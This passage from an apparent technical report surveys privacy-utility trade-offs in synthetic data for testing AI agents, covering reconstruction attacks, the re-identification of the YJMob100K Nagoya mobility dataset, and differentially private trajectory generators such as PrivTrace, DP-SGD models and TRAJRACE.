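*Revealing information while preserving privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) showed that there is a limit to how accurate any method's answers can be while still protecting everyone, so a less strict alternative to differential privacy would face it too. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives an accessible version of the argument.

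A hypothetical database records whether each of 100 people called an ambulance for an overdose. An attacker knows everyone's other details and can ask how many people in any group made such a call. Each answer may be off by up to 5. The attacker asks about every possible group, then writes down any list of 100 guesses whose count for each group is within 5 of the answer given.

This list must be right about at least 80 people. If it were wrong about more than 20, it would be wrong in the same direction about more than 10 of them, for instance by showing no overdose for 11 people who all had one. But the attacker has also asked about exactly these 11 people. Their true count is 11 and the list's count is 0, and no answer can be within 5 of both.

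Asking about every possible group in a database of 100 people would take about 10^30 questions, so this attack is impractical. Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack, in which the number of random questions grows only in proportion to the number of people, *n*. It requires more accurate answers, with errors well below √*n*, which is 100 for a database of 10,000 people. An ordinary optimisation program can then recover nearly all the secrets.

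The conclusion is only as good as its premises:

- The attacker needs many answers. A holder who publishes a handful of tables is safe from this attack. A detailed synthetic population is different, because anyone who has it can count any group in it. If all those counts were accurate, publishing it would amount to answering all the questions at once.
- The answers have to be very accurate. An error of about √*n* is roughly what a tester would get by using a random half of the records, which is often good enough. But an error of that size does not guarantee privacy. The random half prevents the attacker from reconstructing most of the database, yet it may expose everyone who is in it.
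- The questions have to be varied enough. Simple histograms, such as the number of calls in each district, escape the argument, and differential privacy can answer them with errors far below √*n*. Counts for combinations of characteristics generally do not escape, and these are what the flood agent needed.
- The attacker has to know a lot about the people beforehand. This is the weakest premise in practice, and Gadotti and colleagues found little research on how well reconstruction works against real published statistics.

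In the best-known practical test, the US Census Bureau attacked its own 2010 tables. Its chief scientist said the attack could ultimately re-identify at least 17% of the population. Critics replied that many different reconstructions fitted the tables, and that one could guess people's characteristics at least as well from general statistics about their area. A later attack, by researchers including some from the Bureau, reached 95% accuracy on the most vulnerable records, far above what such guessing achieves. As of their 2024 review, Gadotti and colleagues knew of no one who had disputed this result. So the theoretical danger seems real for unusual people in very detailed tables, but remains contested for typical people.

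### Synthetic data does not escape the conflict

Companies have promoted synthetic data as a way to protect privacy without losing accuracy, arguing that artificial records don't describe real people. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, tested this with hospital records from Texas and a standard dataset on incomes. They trained generators on 1,000 real records at a time and had an attacker guess from the artificial records whether a certain person had been among the 1,000. The attacker targeted five people chosen at random and five outliers, such as patients with extremely high bills. The researchers measured "privacy gain", defined as 1 minus the attacker's advantage. A gain of 1 means that the attacker learned nothing from the artificial data, and 0 means that publishing the real records would have been no worse for privacy.

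The randomly chosen people were almost perfectly safe, but the outliers were not. Against a simple attack based on summary statistics, four of the five Texas outliers had an average privacy gain below 0.8 with all three ordinary generators. With CTGAN, a neural network generator, one patient's gain was nearly 0. Nobody could predict who would be exposed, because that changed with the generator and the attack.

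Stadler and colleagues then tested two generators with differential privacy, PrivBayes and PATE-GAN. With ε = 0.1, the privacy gain should have been at least 0.89 for everyone, but it was below 0.1 for two outliers. The software was at fault because it took the range of possible values from the real records, so a single enormous bill widened the range of the artificial bills. When the researchers set the ranges without using the real records, most outliers had the promised protection.

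This protection made the data less useful. A program trained to predict patients' risk of dying was right 72.2% of the time with the real records, 68.0% with records from an ordinary generator and 62.0% with records from PrivBayes, even at the weak privacy setting of ε = 10. With real records sanitised in the traditional way, by grouping categories, deleting rare ones, capping high values and enforcing *k*-anonymity, it was right 70.5% of the time.

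In the most telling experiment, including one outlier patient in the real data made a correct prediction for a similar patient 19 percentage points more likely. Traditional sanitising preserved this benefit but left the outlier exposed, with a privacy gain below 0.3. PrivBayes with ε = 1 raised the privacy gain to at least 0.77 but cut the benefit to 2 percentage points, because it protected the outlier by removing the influence that had helped the similar patient.

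Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off*, dispute these findings. They point out that the simulated cases without the target contained no other outliers, so the attacker only had to notice whether there was any outlier. When they added a different outlier to those cases, the attacker raised many more false alarms. This is a good objection for large populations, where an exceptional bill could belong to many people, but it would offer little reassurance in a rural province with only one such patient.

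Sarmin and colleagues also consider the comparison unfair, because Stadler and colleagues capped extreme values before the traditional sanitising but not before generating synthetic data. When Sarmin and colleagues applied capping to both and tested each method at several strengths, they found that synthetic data offered the better combination of privacy and usefulness. That undermines the claim that synthetic data is no better than the traditional methods, but not the claim that protecting outliers means losing them, since capping itself removes what makes them unusual.

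Another of their arguments seems mistaken. They say differential privacy appears to fail because data with and without the outlier follow different distributions. But the inequality has to hold for any two datasets that differ in one person, however unusual that person is.

The same experiments also support the idea that a large ε can protect better than the formula implies. With PrivBayes at ε = 10, one outlier had a privacy gain of 0.77, so an attacker starting from even odds would guess right about 62% of the time, compared with the formula's maximum of more than 99.99%. A stronger attack might do better.

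### Reducing the cost

Privacy and accuracy conflict much less for large groups, because the noise does not grow with the number of people. A flow of 4,000 trips at ε = 1 has the same relative error as a flow of 400 at ε = 10, so a city with ten times the traffic can offer far stronger protection for the same accuracy. Stadler and colleagues' results fit this pattern. When they used 5,000 records instead of 1,000, accuracy with PrivBayes at ε = 10 rose from 62.0% to 68.4%, almost matching the ordinary generator's 68.9%.

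Data for one stated use can also be much more accurate than data for every use. The town in the flood example could have published the number of old people without cars directly. One person changes this number by at most 1, so with ε = 1 the noise would have a standard deviation of 1.4, and the agent would have planned for roughly 38 to 42 people instead of 25. If the town had split the same ε equally among 100 such counts, each count's noise would have had a standard deviation of 141, more than the whole population. But publishing only the count that is needed requires knowing the question in advance, and a tester who wants to find out how an agent fails often doesn't know which detail will matter.

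Developers can build part of a simulated environment from public data such as road maps, timetables and hospital locations, which need no added noise. They can also learn some general patterns from public datasets and use the privacy budget for the rest. *Trustworthy Agentic AI via Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Data* (Seneviratne, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that stronger guarantees typically lower the performance of models trained on synthetic financial data, but that carefully designed generators can preserve useful information. Developers can also add the noise while training the generator.

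Public data helps more when it closely matches the private data. In the Texas experiments, Stadler and colleagues took the ranges of hospital charges from a different year's records. With an ordinary generator, the average accommodation charge in the synthetic data was off by about $215,000, although the real average was around $10,000. Taking the ranges from the source data reduced the error to $9,000, but the privacy gain fell to 0.35 or less for three of the five outliers. Capping the charges would probably have helped. However, the most valuable data is often valuable because nobody has published anything similar.

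### Why rare people and rare events suffer most

These remedies do little for the flow of 4 trips. The group is small, a count designed for it helps only if someone thought to include one, and public data rarely describe it in detail. A data holder may even remove the flow, as Google did with every flow whose noisy count was below 100. Gary Howarth, who helped write the NIST guidelines, explains that small groups "tend to stand out more" and so may need more noise to protect them.

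The inequality makes this loss unavoidable for a single person. Suppose one caller last year described a heart attack so strangely that a dispatch agent would misclassify it. If a generator with ε = 1 would produce a similar call in 1% of its test environments without this caller's record, it can do so in at most 2.7% with the record. Any method that reliably reproduced this call would also reliably reveal that the caller was in the data.

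The limit loosens quickly as more people share the same trait. For five such callers, the factor is e^5, or about 148, so the inequality hardly restricts how often such calls appear. However, a generator may still leave them out.

Rare people are therefore harder to preserve in the data than rare days. If a flood that happens once in ten years keeps 5,000 people from travelling, noise with a standard deviation of 14 would barely obscure the change in that day's flows. But the same noise would hide the three people whom the flood cuts off from their dialysis clinic. Those three may matter more to a safety test than the 5,000, because they could die if the agent sends the vehicles elsewhere.

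Noise also distorts the weights that testers need when they make rare cases more common. If an emergency affected four people last year and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, the published number could easily be 2 or 6. The estimated contribution of that emergency to the agent's failure rate would then be half or one and a half times what it should be. This may be tolerable for known dangers, and a tester can always write a known case, such as a dialysis patient, into the simulation by hand. Testers can't do that for a danger nobody has thought of, which might have appeared only in the records of one or two real people.

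## Re-identifying a Japanese movement dataset stripped of places and dates

Differential privacy distorts small flows so much that many data holders still protect movement records by removing identifying details instead. YJMob100K, a public dataset of 100,000 Japanese phone users, omits more than most, leaving out the city's name and every date as well as users' names. Researchers recovered the city and the dates using public population maps and a holiday calendar.

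### Why a few points single people out

*Unique in the Crowd*, a 2013 study by de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues, found that four points can single out 95% of people in fifteen months of phone records, which gave each person's nearest antenna hour by hour. When the researchers made the data coarser in space and time, the share of people who could be singled out fell only with about the tenth root of the resolution. By that rule, data ten times as coarse would still single out about four-fifths as many people.

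Critics replied that anyone is unique in a small enough dataset. One critic, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only 1% of people in a dataset of about 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested El Emam's method on real records. It predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the true figure was about 70%. The method assumes that everyone who is not unique matches exactly one other person, which is the most favourable case for privacy. In the researchers' own statistical model, four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. The minimum they could derive mathematically is 22% with four points and 87% with five.

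### What the publishers hid

The records come from smartphones with apps made by Yahoo Japan, now LY Corporation. Yabe, Tsubouchi and colleagues (*YJMob100K*, 2024) divided a metropolitan area into a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each 500 metres wide, and replaced every position with the coordinates of its cell. They converted times to half-hour slots and dates to day numbers from 0 to 74. A row therefore records only that, for example, person 2 was in cell (35, 33) on day 3, in slot 28. There are 111.5 million such rows, or about 1,100 per person. A second file covers 25,000 people over 60 ordinary days and 15 days of an unnamed emergency.

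The publishers also required users to sign a separate consent form for location data and did not let outside researchers see the raw records. The rules of a prediction contest based on the data, set out in *Metropolitan Scale and Longitudinal Dataset of Anonymized Human Mobility Trajectories* (Yabe, Tsubouchi and colleagues, 2023), forbade any attempt to re-identify people. But New York University's ethics office relied on the absence of real dates and coordinates when it decided that the dataset did not count as research on human subjects.

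### Finding the city

In *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, Pintér (2024) first identified the city, mostly by visual inspection. The publishers had said that the data came from a big metropolitan area in Japan, and the country's five largest cities are all near the sea, so two large empty patches on a map of activity per cell could be water. When Pintér rotated and reflected the map, the patches matched Ise Bay and Mikawa Bay, south of Nagoya. A program that slides one image over another then located the grid on a real map.

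Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *Breaking Anonymity at Scale*, turned this into a search that needs no eye for coastlines:

1. Count the records in each cell to get a map of density.
2. Produce eight versions of the map by flipping and turning it, in case the publishers had done so.
3. Divide each version into 25 blocks, each 20 kilometres across, and compare it with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities.
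4. Choose the city and orientation with the highest rank correlation.

Nagoya was clearly the best match, with a correlation close to 1. The researchers then shifted the grid in small steps until the fit stopped improving. They describe the result as precise to the metre, which seems too strong because each record gives only a 500-metre cell, and Pintér puts the possible error in the whole grid's position at up to 500 metres in each direction.

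Pintér could still find Nagoya after merging the cells into larger squares, 4 kilometres wide, and adjusting one threshold. The method also located Toronto, London, Helsinki and Dallas–Fort Worth in other datasets, so it does not depend on Nagoya's bays. For cities without a distinctive coast, Pintér compared activity with maps of residential, retail and industrial land. In all these tests, however, the program searched only the area around a city Pintér had already chosen. Finding an unknown city anywhere in the world would take far more computing.

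The publishers in effect demonstrated the weakness themselves. To show that their sample was representative, they estimated where each person lived and compared the totals with the census. The correlation for cities and towns was 0.967. An attacker who does not know the city can run much the same comparison against each candidate city.

### Finding the dates

To recover the dates, Mishra and colleagues counted the active users in each half-hour in the ten cells with the most residents. They then sorted the 75 days into two groups by the shape of each day's activity curve. One group had sharp morning and evening commuting peaks, while activity in the other rose and fell gently. The groups alternated in runs of five working days and two days off, so day 0 had to be a Sunday.

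On five weekdays, people behaved as if it were a weekend. Four were Mondays, when public holidays often fall in Japan, but day 37 was a Tuesday. The researchers matched day 37 to each Tuesday holiday between 2015 and 2024 and checked whether the other four days would also fall on holidays. Only one match worked, and it put day 0 on 15 September 2019.

| Day in the dataset | Date in 2019 | Holiday |
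|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 September | Respect for the Aged Day |
| 8 | 23 September | Autumn Equinox |
| 29 | 14 October | Health and Sports Day |
| 37 | 22 October | Enthronement of the emperor |
| 50 | 4 November | Culture Day (observed) |

A collapse in activity on day 27 confirmed the result. In the new calendar, day 27 was 12 October, the day Typhoon Hagibis reached Japan. In 2023, Yabe and colleagues had attributed the drop to a data collection issue. Their 2024 description repeats that explanation but also attributes the drop to a natural disaster that they could not name without revealing the location. Anyone who had already identified Nagoya could look up the disaster.

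Crowds at the Port Messe exhibition centre provided another check. The number of people in that cell rose during each of the six events held there in the period. It was highest during the Nagoya Motor Show, which had about 205,900 visitors.

### What an attacker could learn about a person

The attack is dangerous because it lets people use outside knowledge to search the dataset. Learning that the 100,000 unnamed people lived around Nagoya in the autumn of 2019 is harmless in itself. But suppose a man knows that a colleague visited the motor show on a certain afternoon. Before the attack, he could not have looked her up, because he could not convert the place and time into a cell and a slot. Now he can, and if he also knows where she was on one other occasion, he may find her record, which shows 75 days of her movements.

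Knowing where someone lives and works would often be enough to identify them in the dataset. Mishra and colleagues estimated each person's home and workplace from the cells they visited most at night and during office hours. For 67,342 of the 100,000 people, nobody else in the dataset had the same combination of home and work. Some people could be identified from less, since about a tenth of the cells had only one visitor in the whole period. More than 4,000 trajectories passed through cells with at most three visitors.

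The researchers did not identify anyone. Their figures show how many records are unique, not how many people an attacker could name. The dataset covers about 5% of the population according to the publishers, and about 1% by Pintér's estimate. If two points match a single record, that record may belong to a stranger who was in the same places, while the colleague is not in the data at all. An attacker can rule this out by knowing that she is included or by having more points to check. Needing this extra information makes the attack harder for a curious neighbour, but probably not for a company with its own location records.

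Larger cells would do more to protect individuals than to hide the city's identity. With cells 1 kilometre wide, 35% of people still had their four most visited places in four different cells, and with 4-kilometre cells only 5% did. Pintér calls these people identifiable, but the test is loose because it does not check whether anyone else has the same four cells.

### Moving each point by a random distance

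Mishra and colleagues tried three ways of protecting the dataset. The first adds planar noise, which moves each recorded position in a random direction by a random distance. It meets a standard called geo-indistinguishability, which Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012) proposed in *Geo-Indistinguishability* for people who want to ask their phone for nearby restaurants without revealing exactly where they are. A method *K* meets the standard if, for any two true locations *x* and *x′* and any set *Z* of possible reports,

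P[*K*(*x*) ∈ *Z*] ≤ e^(ε·*d*(*x*, *x′*)) · P[*K*(*x′*) ∈ *Z*],

where *d* is the distance between the two locations. The inequality resembles differential privacy, but the protection weakens with distance. An observer can easily tell Paris from London and has trouble telling one street from the next. Here ε is a quantity per unit of distance, so 0.001 per metre is the same as 1 per kilometre. At that setting the reported point lies 2 kilometres from the true one on average, and within 1 kilometre only 26% of the time.

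Mishra and colleagues set the noise for a radius of 1 kilometre. The attack still found Nagoya, which is unsurprising because shifts of a kilometre or two hardly change the population of a block 20 kilometres wide. The estimates of where people lived became only somewhat less accurate.

The reason is that the same places recur in a person's record. Suppose 300 of the records come from home, and the phone adds fresh noise to each with ε = 1 per kilometre. A single point is then typically more than a kilometre off, but the average of all 300 is off by only about 140 metres, less than the width of a cell. Andrés and colleagues had recommended the technique only for small numbers of points, because protecting *n* points separately weakens the guarantee for the whole set from ε to *n*ε. A phone could avoid the averaging problem by always reporting the same false home, but that home would then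 appear in the person's record as regularly as the real one would have.

### Reporting a random cell

Generalised randomised response is a form of local differential privacy. For each record, the phone reports the true cell with a certain probability and otherwise picks one of the other cells at random. With *k* cells, the probability of the truth is

*p* = e^ε / (e^ε + *k* − 1).

With *k* = 2 and ε = 1, this gives the 73% figure from the commuting survey. But the Nagoya grid has 40,000 cells, so *k* = 40,000. For a phone to report its true cell half the time, e^ε has to equal 39,999, so ε is about 10.6. With ε = 1, the phone reports its true cell about once in 14,700 reports.

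The next table shows the consequences for a person with 300 records from home. The last column is the standard deviation of the error when a city estimates how many people are in a nearly empty cell during one half-hour and corrects for the known share of false reports. It assumes 31,000 reports from the whole region, the average in the dataset.

| ε per record | Chance of reporting the true cell | True reports of home, out of 300 | Error in the count for a quiet cell |
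|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007% | 0.02 | 20,500 people |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.06 | 5,500 people |
| 6 | 1% | 3 | 88 people |
| 10.6 | 50% | 150 | 1 person |

With ε = 2, the person's home is safe, but the estimate is useless because the error for one cell is almost a fifth of everyone reporting in the region. With ε = 6, the cell with the most reports is often the person's home, even though 99% of the reports are false, because the false reports scatter over 40,000 cells and rarely hit the same cell three times. The map is also still too inaccurate for a village.

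Up to about ε = 2, Mishra and colleagues could identify far fewer homes and workplaces, but the estimated population distribution was badly distorted. From about ε = 6, the distribution came close to the real one, but the share of homes and workplaces they could identify rose back towards its original level. They measured the distortion by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. This is a reasonable measure for someone who wants a population map, but it does not indicate how much an agent's score would change.

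### Breaking up the map

As a last, deliberately extreme defence, Mishra and colleagues shuffled the cells separately for each person, so that neighbouring cells in the data were no longer neighbours in reality. The correlation with the census fell to about 0.4, and estimates of homes and workplaces became very inaccurate. Nagoya was still the best match, more than 10 percentage points ahead of any other city. The researchers consider the shuffled dataset nearly unusable for most purposes.

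It is not clear why so much of the city's layout survived the shuffle. If the shuffle had swapped each person's cells with cells anywhere on the map, crowded and empty areas should have evened out, leaving nothing to match. The result would make more sense if it only swapped each person's own cells with one another, because most people spend their time in one part of the region. In that case, a more thorough shuffle might have hidden the city.

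Mishra and colleagues conclude that current methods are "fundamentally ill-equipped" to protect detailed movement records without severely damaging the data. Their experiments support this for methods that alter each person's points one at a time. They did not test having a trusted data holder add noise to totals, which can be far more accurate at the same ε. They also did not test artificial trajectories. They considered PrivTrace, which generates them under differential privacy, but set it aside because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of cells.

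### Testers need the same patterns

An ambulance agent has to know where people are and how that changes between a Tuesday morning and a Saturday night. The attack used the same information, identifying the city from its population density and the dates from the weekly rhythm and its interruptions. A publisher could remove these clues only by spreading people evenly over the map and making every day alike, and a test in such a city could not show whether an agent anticipates demand.

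Removing only the five holidays and the day of the typhoon would have made the calendar much harder to reconstruct, although the exhibition crowds would still have been in the data. But those six days are among the most useful for a test, because an agent that has learned the normal week will make its mistakes when the routine changes. Yabe and colleagues advise users to leave out day 27 in any case. This is sensible for predicting ordinary movement, but a tester who does so loses the only day on which a typhoon emptied the streets.

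Hiding the place also hindered people who respected the publishers' wishes more than anyone determined to get around them. Without coordinates, a developer cannot add the real roads, hospitals and ambulance stations. The publishers say the data are meant for comparing prediction methods and not for urban research, but researchers who wanted to do urban research used the recovered map. *Quantifying Barriers of Urban Mobility* (2023), a study of how boundaries divide cities, applied Pintér's reconstruction and found that groups of cells linked by frequent trips matched the borders of municipalities around Nagoya.

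YJMob100K has become a standard benchmark for simulated cities. Li and colleagues use it to check GenWorld, and *CityBehavEx*, which compares its simulated residents with the same records, openly names the city as Nagoya. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) uses it to examine how much movement-prediction models memorise from their training data. Such memorisation is a second way the data could leak through a test environment, since a simulator trained on real trajectories might reproduce some of them.

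Mishra and colleagues reported their findings to the publishers and the Japanese data protection authority. In December 2025, New York University and LY Corporation released another set of movement records, previously available only to contest participants. The description of the *SIGSPATIAL GISCUP 2025 Human Mobility Prediction Challenge* (2025) data repeats the earlier assurance that the files do not reveal actual times or coordinates or identify individuals.

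## Generating artificial movement records under differential privacy

The defences that Mishra and colleagues tried on the Nagoya data altered each person's points one at a time. A data holder can instead use everyone's records together to estimate how people move, add noise to the estimate and generate new trajectories from it. The noise then distorts the result less because it is spread across thousands of people, and generating more simulated residents does not weaken the privacy protection.

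### Noisy transition tables

The simplest such estimate is a table of how often people go from each place to the next. PrivTrace, a generator from 2023, uses two of them. Buchholz, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?*, describe its three steps:

1. PrivTrace divides the map into cells, adapting the grid to how busy each part is.
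2. It estimates, with noise, how likely people are to move from one cell to another. One table considers only the current cell, and the other also considers the cell before it.
3. It generates each trajectory as a random walk, drawing one cell after another from the tables.

The second table helps a simulated driver keep going in the same direction, but it is enormous. A grid of 100 cells has a million possible sequences of three, and the Nagoya grid, with 40,000 cells, has 64 trillion. Nearly all of these counts are zero or close to it, and the noise added to them is as large as the noise added to the count for the busiest road.

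At a hypothetical junction, 2,000 recorded trips went straight on, 400 turned left and 5 turned right, towards a dialysis clinic. Noise with a standard deviation of 14 trips, as in the earlier examples, hardly changes the first two counts. The third falls below zero about 30% of the time, and a generator would then normally treat the turn as one that nobody takes. About one time in nine, the third count comes out above 20, which makes the turn more than four times as common as it should be.

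### Clipped and noised gradients

A neural network can take account of a whole trip instead of the last two cells. During training, a program repeatedly calculates how to change the network's weights so that its output looks more like the real data. This direction of change is the gradient. The standard private version of the procedure is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent:

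1. The program draws a random batch of trajectories and calculates a separate gradient for each.
2. It shortens ("clips") every gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no trajectory can influence the weights by more than that.
3. It adds up the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to the maximum length, and changes the weights accordingly.
4. It repeats this many thousands of times while an accounting program keeps track of the total ε.

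Clipping probably affects unusual trips the most, because a network that reproduces a trip badly tends to produce a large gradient for it.

Buchholz and colleagues measured how much DP-SGD degrades the output of three kinds of generative model. A diffusion model turns random noise into a trajectory step by step. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress trajectories into a few numbers and expand them again. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the generator's output from real data. The researchers trained these models on 1.56 million taxi trips in Porto and on GeoLife, a set of 69,504 trajectories from 182 people in Beijing. They then compared 3,000 artificial trajectories with 3,000 real ones on eleven measures, covering the distribution of points over the map, the shape and length of trips, and the pairing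 of starts with destinations.

The next table shows two of the eleven measures. Overlap compares the busiest 5% of map cells in the real and artificial data, and 1 means that the cells are the same. Trip error compares the pairs of districts that trips connect, and 0 means no difference. The neural generators in the table use no details of real trips when they generate new ones.

| Generator | Overlap, Porto | Trip error, Porto | Overlap, GeoLife | Trip error, GeoLife |
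|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no guarantee | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Diffusion, ε = 10 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| VAE, no guarantee | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| VAE, ε = 10 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| GAN, no guarantee | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| GAN, ε = 10 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| PrivTrace, ε = 10 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

On Porto, the private diffusion model puts most of the traffic in the right places. On GeoLife, which has less than a twentieth as many trajectories, it misses most of the busiest cells. Increasing ε improves the overlap on GeoLife slowly, from 0.08 at ε = 5 to 0.26 at 10, 0.57 at 20 and 0.64 at 50, still well short of the 0.83 without a privacy guarantee. Buchholz and colleagues conclude that private generators are currently feasible only with large datasets and for limited purposes, such as rough maps of density.

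They also conclude that neural generators are about as good as PrivTrace or better. This is clearly true for Porto. On GeoLife, the private GAN reproduced the overall distribution of points better, but PrivTrace did better on both measures in the table, which matter more to an agent that has to station vehicles. PrivTrace may also have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers used the settings in its public code, which differ from those in its original paper. The paper's formulas produced too many states for the program to finish.

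These results are less private than "ε = 10" suggests, because the guarantee covers single trajectories. Each person in GeoLife contributes about 300 training trajectories, and adding ε across them gives a total of about 3,000 per person. The Porto figure is more meaningful for a passenger who took one taxi than for a driver who made thousands of trips.

### Why the GAN came out ahead

Without a privacy guarantee, the diffusion model produced the best Porto data when given details of real trips, such as their start and end points, and the VAE was slightly ahead on GeoLife. With DP-SGD, the GAN was best on both datasets by most measures of where the points lie. Buchholz and colleagues conclude that a data holder should not assume the best generator without privacy will still be the best once privacy is added.

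The researchers are unsure why the order changed. One possible reason is that they applied DP-SGD only to the GAN's generator, which has about half as many weights as the other models, so the noise was smaller relative to each update. The ordinary GAN was also a weak starting point. They updated its generator less often to keep training stable, but it still performed worse than the other models when given as many updates.

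A more worrying possible reason is that the researchers trained the discriminator, the only part of a GAN that receives real trajectories, without noise. They argue that this does no harm as long as nobody releases the discriminator. But DP-SGD limits the influence of each item in a batch, and the generator's batches consist of random inputs, not real people's trips. A single real trip can change the discriminator, which then affects the gradient of every item in the generator's batch. Noise large enough to hide one clipped gradient does not necessarily hide a change in all of them.

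The GAN as described does not have the stated guarantee unless someone can prove a limit on how much one trip affects the discriminator. Without such a proof, its lead is weak evidence that GANs suit differential privacy better. The usual remedy is to clip the discriminator's gradients and add noise to them instead, since the generator learns about real people only through the discriminator. It is unknown whether the GAN would still perform best after that change. The results for the diffusion model and the VAE do not have this problem, but all the comparisons are somewhat uncertain because each configuration ran only five times.

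### Teachers that vote

Another method adds noise to votes instead of gradients. The data holder divides the real records into many separate groups and trains one model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers vote on whether an artificial trajectory looks real, and the generator receives only the noisy total. If each person's records are in only one group, they can change at most one vote.

Voting favours common routes even without added noise. If 900 of 1,000 teachers vote for a commuter route, noise of a few votes makes no difference. A mountain track that appears in the records of only three groups gets three votes, so the generator learns to avoid it.

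*PateGail* (2024) combines this idea with imitation learning, in which the generator chooses a simulated person's next place step by step and is rewarded for choices that resemble real ones. It can do this without collecting everyone's trajectories in one place. Ma, Bharadva and colleagues extended the method in *PateGAIL++* (2026) because existing private generators often handle varied patterns of movement poorly. Their version adjusts the noise to each sample's sensitivity, and one form of it needs no trusted server. They report a better balance of privacy and usefulness than rival methods on a real dataset.

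Adjusting the noise in this way should make ordinary journeys more accurate. If the most sensitive samples are the unusual journeys, as seems likely, their accuracy will improve less. A test of everyday traffic would then improve more than a test of how an agent handles rare journeys.

### Noise added on the phone

Most of the methods so far need a trusted party. *Impact of federated data with local differential privacy for human mobility modeling* (Gibbs, Musolesi and colleagues, 2026) examines local differential privacy, where the difficulty is how much noise each phone has to add.

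The usefulness of the counts depends heavily on the size of the areas and time windows. In an invented example, 100,000 phones report which area of a city they are in, with a total ε of 1 per phone per day. With one of the most accurate known ways of encoding the answers, the count for each area has an error of about 600 people, however many areas there are. If the phones report several times a day, they have to divide the ε among the reports.

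| Reports per day | Typical error per area | People an area needs for an error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 6,000 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 24 | 15,000 | 150,000 |

Merging ten small areas into one cuts the relative error to about a tenth, because the count grows while the noise stays the same. Hourly counts would not work in this example, since even an area containing the whole city would be too small. The city could use four six-hour windows instead, but these would hide the rush hour. A station with 6,000 passengers between 8 and 9 and 1,000 in each of the next five hours would appear to have about 1,800 in each of the six hours.

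In *Risk-aware Road-network Trajectory Synthesis under Local Differential Privacy*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the public road map to try to preserve accuracy. In their system, TRAJRACE, the phone cuts each trip into pieces of at most 30 road segments and reports the start and length of each piece with noise. For every turn, it reports the current segment truthfully and the next one with noise, choosing only among roads that connect to the current one. The server corrects for the known share of false answers and generates new trips as random walks along the roads.

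The map helps by limiting the number of possible answers. With ε = 1, a phone would report the true road segment 58% of the time when choosing among three exits at a junction, but 0.02% of the time when choosing among all 12,937 segments in the Chengdu data.

TRAJRACE outperformed three earlier systems on most measures in tests on taxi trips from Porto, ride-hailing trips from Chengdu and artificial trips on the roads of Oldenburg. At a privacy setting of 1, its density error for Porto was 0.26, compared with 0.44 for the best rival, and its trip error was 0.44, compared with 0.86. For Chengdu, it was only slightly better on trip error and was worse on length. The rivals define what they protect differently, so equal settings do not mean equal privacy.

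Xiang and colleagues claim only that TRAJRACE protects the next road segment once the current one is known. A car that turns from Main Street into Mill Lane sends a noisy report of the turn, but its next report gives Mill Lane as the true current segment. The reports carry no names or sequence information, but a server that recorded arrival times or network addresses could probably link them. Local noise is supposed to spare people from having to trust the server not to do this.

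It is also unclear how much of the result comes from people's movements. A piece of a Chengdu trip has about 26 turns, so setting ε to 1 leaves at most about 0.04 per turn on average. At a junction with three exits, a phone then reports the true exit 34% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. An average road segment has only about 200 reports, so chance alone shifts each exit's share by about 3 percentage points. The estimated turns on most roads must therefore be largely noise, although those on the busiest roads may be more accurate. A comparison with random walks on the same map, which use no personal data, would show how much the phones' reports add.

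### Generators that only seem private

Given these drawbacks, a data holder may prefer to use a generator with no formal guarantee and check its output. Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues (2026) examined three such generators in *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators*. They first proposed a common way to measure usefulness, because developers tend to choose different measures, which makes their results hard to compare. A tester picks at least one measure for each of eight categories and gets a list of eight numbers.

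| | Single statistics | Relations | Realism | Use in a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories | Average speed | Distances between trajectories | Fit with the road network | Predicting the next location |
| Single points | Popularity of places | Moves from place to place | Share of points in implausible places | Predicting traffic flow |

The list does not identify the best generator, because the tester has to decide which numbers matter. On GeoLife, Cherigui and colleagues judged two generators, LSTM-TrajGAN and exGAN, to be very close to the original data. This seems generous, because although both reproduced the distances between trajectories almost perfectly, their ranking of places by popularity had no correlation with the real one. Programs that predicted a person's next location were right 51% of the time with real data and 13% to 14% with the artificial data. A simulated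 city built from such data would be a poor test environment for a dispatch agent, even if its trips had the right shapes.

Cherigui and colleagues advise against rewarding a generator for producing trips close to particular real ones, since closeness may be a sign of copying. Three of the eleven measures in the study by Buchholz and colleagues reward this closeness. A private generator may score badly on them because it avoids copying real trips.

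LSTM-TrajGAN and exGAN are what Cherigui and colleagues call blurring models. They take a real trajectory and return an altered version of it, so each artificial trip is based on one real trip. Their developers considered them private because software that matches trips to people was less accurate on their output. For LSTM-TrajGAN, the matching accuracy fell from 94% on real trips to 46% on blurred ones. But the software had been trained only on real trips. When Cherigui and colleagues also trained it on blurred trips, its accuracy rose to 76%.

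They then designed a membership inference attack to find out whether a particular trajectory was among the inputs:

1. The attacker obtains similar movement data and trains a copy of the blurring model on part of it.
2. The attacker blurs a second part and leaves a third part alone.
3. The attacker measures how close the real trajectories in both of these parts are to the blurred ones, and sets a threshold between the two averages.
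4. If the target's trajectory is closer than the threshold to any trajectory in the released data, the attacker concludes that it was among the inputs.

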